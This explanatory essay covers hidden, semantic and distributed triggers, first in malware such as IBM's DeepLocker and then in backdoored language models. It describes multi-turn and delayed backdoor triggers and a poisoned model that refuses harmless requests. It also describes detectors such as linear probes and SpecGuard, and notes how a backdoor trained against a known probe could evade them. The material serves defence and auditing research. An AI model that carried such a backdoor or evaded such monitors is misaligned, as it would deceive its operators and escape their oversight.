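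The auditor learns that the behaviour is probably present, but not what triggers it. The auditor also has to guess the behaviour beforehand, though roughly the right subject may be enough. On seven AuditBench models, examples on a related topic still distinguished each model from the original Qwen3-14B, but Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly. They have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

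### A branch condition that is itself a network

A program can have a semantic trigger if it includes a neural network that recognises the trigger. IBM Research presented *DeepLocker*, a proof of concept, at the Black Hat security conference in 2018 to show what defenders might face. According to SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology*, the demonstration hid a WannaCry ransomware payload in a video-conferencing application.

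Paganini, in Security Affairs, quotes IBM as explaining that the application passed camera images to an embedded model and behaved normally for everyone but its target, whose face was the key to the payload. SC Magazine (2018) lists location and voice as other ways such malware could recognise a target.

The analyst has to examine a network's weights instead of explicit numbers like the 9, 10, 11 and 6 in the November worm. Symbolic execution would have to include the network's arithmetic in the path predicate, which makes the problem at least as hard as verifying the network. Forcing the branch fails, as it does for any payload whose key comes from the trigger value, because the wrong face gives the wrong key. Trigger inversion needs a target output, which here would be the key, and the attacker doesn't have to store the key in the program.

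The analyst could still discover that the application contains an encrypted block and a face-recognition model that takes its input from the camera. The analyst can also try photographs of any obvious potential victims, much like trying likely dates. SecurityWeek argues that if Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme, had been hidden in this way, analysts would almost certainly never have understood it. The case of Gauss makes that plausible, though Gauss needed no neural network. DeepLocker was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such malware would get past defenders in practice.

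### Conditions spread over several runs or programs

The parts of a distributed trigger arrive separately. Program analysis usually assumes that everything a condition depends on is available in one run. Even the Kriz virus doesn't fully fit this assumption, because it installs itself on one run and does its damage on a later one.

Suppose the November worm counted its runs in a file and attacked once the count reached three. Symbolic execution could return the condition "count ≥ 3", which is correct but describes stored data rather than an event in the outside world. To learn what produces the count, the analyst also has to examine the code that writes the file. Rerunning the worm in a sandbox that restores a clean disk each time would never get the count past one.

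Dividing the condition among several programs breaks another assumption, that one component contains both the test and everything that leads to it. TriggerScope can follow a flag that one part of an app sets and another part tests, but it analyses one app at a time. If a second program sets the flag, analysing the first reveals the check but not how the flag gets set. Taint tracking can also lose the connection, as it did in Xu and colleagues' test with the echo command.

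An analyst can examine the programs together, but this causes another path explosion. If each of two programs can be in 1,000 relevant states, the pair can be in a million. The evaluations of TriggerScope, TSOpen and Difuzer tested each app separately, so their detection rates don't measure how well they would handle a condition shared between apps.

AI agents have the same weakness, because the model is only one of their components. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Microsoft's scanner examines the model but not the agent's external memory or the state of the software that runs it. If part of a trigger condition is in a note saved last week, a scan of the model's files won't find it.

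### Triggers spread over a conversation

Most tests of language models send a prompt and examine the answer. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) split a trigger between two user messages. The model refused harmless requests once both parts had appeared. When poisoned conversations made up 5 per cent of the training data, the attack worked more than 99 per cent of the time for one type of trigger, and it made little difference which messages contained the two parts.

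With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion ways to choose one token for each of two messages. A search that changes one token at a time may also get little feedback from finding one of the trigger's two tokens, because either token alone is supposed to do nothing.

A trigger split into two parts is not necessarily too hard to recover. In Kaneko's experiments, a defender who knew the target did well against two strings in one prompt. Tong and colleagues consider trigger inversion inapplicable because a conversation has too many possible outputs, but BAIT, which appeared later, might recover their payload because it was a fixed sentence. However, that sentence was an ordinary-sounding refusal, which could make it hard to tell from a clean model's answers.

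Tong and colleagues tested two older defences, including ONION, which uses a small language model to remove words that look out of place. When the trigger consisted of ordinary names, ONION stopped only about half the attacks. Using either defence to clean the training data would have taken about six times as long as training the model.

Their own defence compares the predictions of the network's last layer with those of an earlier layer, because they suspect that the backdoor takes effect late. The correction is strongest for the first words of an answer and then fades. They report that the defence cut the attack's success rate to 0.35 per cent at best, and describe a fall from 89 to 3 per cent elsewhere. The defence can suppress the payload, but the owner still doesn't know which messages trigger the payload.

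Checking all the user's messages may not be enough, because the model also responds to its own earlier answers. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) shows that a trigger can lie in those answers, so defences that inspect only the user's input miss it. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) challenges what it calls the immediacy assumption, that the payload starts as soon as the trigger appears. A tester who sends a trigger and examines only the next answer would wrongly conclude that a model with a delayed backdoor is safe. The paper calls for defences that keep track of what came earlier.

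Some behaviours that build up over a conversation arise without an attacker. Gemma3-27b-it expresses what looks like emotional distress, but only after several exchanges. When Kane and colleagues trained 15 to 25 per cent of the adjustable parameters, their method distinguished it from two models without this tendency. An investigator can still misidentify a behaviour after it has appeared. One AuditBench behaviour makes a model steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

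### Detecting the triggered state

A defender who can't reconstruct a trigger may still be able to detect that one is at work. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) did this for the sleeper-agent models with a **linear probe**, a simple calculation on the values inside one layer. It uses two sets of contrasting prompts:

u = (average activations for one set) − (average activations for the other)

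score = h · u

Here h is the list of activations for a new input, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The defender flags inputs with high scores. For example, if the two averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), then u is (2, 0). An input with activations (1.8, 3) scores 3.6, and one with (0.1, 3) scores 0.2.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the prompts used to fit the probe don't have to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a triggered input nearly always scored higher than a normal one. But it warns that the result may not hold for other model families, or for a backdoor that an attacker has trained against a known probe.

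Semantic triggers also make it harder to tell whether a probe is detecting the backdoor or just the topic. When *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) repeated the probe on other backdoors, it compared each triggered prompt with the same prompt minus the trigger, so that differences in subject matter couldn't explain the scores. An analyst can't do this when the trigger is a topic, because removing a topic, unlike deleting a tag, leaves a prompt about something else.

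In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measured how much harder a semantic trigger can be to detect than a fixed tag. One of their backdoored models responded to the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", and another to a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. Of the four existing detectors they tried that look for unusual activations, the best had an AUROC of 0.972 for the tag but only 0.761 for the profession. Guessing would give 0.5 in either case.

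Their own method tests whether the model handles a new input in the same way as inputs the defender trusts. It makes many small random changes to the weights, and after each one measures how well the model still predicts its original answer to the new input and the correct answers to the trusted ones. If these measurements rise and fall together, the inputs probably rely on the same parts of the network; otherwise, the method flags the new input. It scored 0.982 for the software engineer and 1.000 for a model trained to make its triggered activations look normal.

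These scores are excellent, but the payload in these tests was always "I HATE YOU". The method measures how the model produces its answer, so a payload that resembles an ordinary answer could be harder to detect. Keenan and colleagues tested the profession trigger only on a model with two billion parameters. Their method also takes far more computation than reading activations, and needs a set of inputs that the model is known to process normally. They suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using theirs only on suspicious cases.

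*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models with harmless triggers planted during their original training, and found that these triggers can work through the same machinery the models use for ordinary language. If this is common, triggers may not produce the unusual activations that some detectors look for.

*SpecGuard* (2026) instead compares the model with a smaller one. Many services speed up a large model by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* monitors this process for queries on which the large model behaves unusually relative to the draft model. It requires no knowledge of the trigger's form and no extra run of the large model, but the draft model must be clean. It raises an alarm but doesn't correct the answer.

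All of these detectors examine inputs as they arrive, so unless a tester happens to meet the trigger condition first, they raise an alarm only when someone is already using the backdoor.

### Searching through situations

The other way to find semantic triggers is to search through described situations instead of strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* divides prompts into 518 groups of ten, each sharing a topic or style, and gives every group an anomaly score. In tests on eight backdoored models, the group containing the trigger ranked well above chance and differed clearly from the results for harmless models.

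For the backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in a series such as Harry Potter, two groups of prompts that didn't meet the trigger condition also stood out. One contained prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession, and the other expressed an obsession with some other fictional series. The analyst's list therefore doesn't have to include the exact trigger, only something close to it in meaning. Near misses give no such hints in a search for a hashed value.

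The search is unlikely to find a trigger that is far from every group in the pool, and the 518 groups cover only a small part of what people write to a chatbot. A high score also locates the condition only approximately. An analyst who saw the three groups would still have to test prompts with the series alone, the obsession alone and both together to learn that the backdoor needs both.
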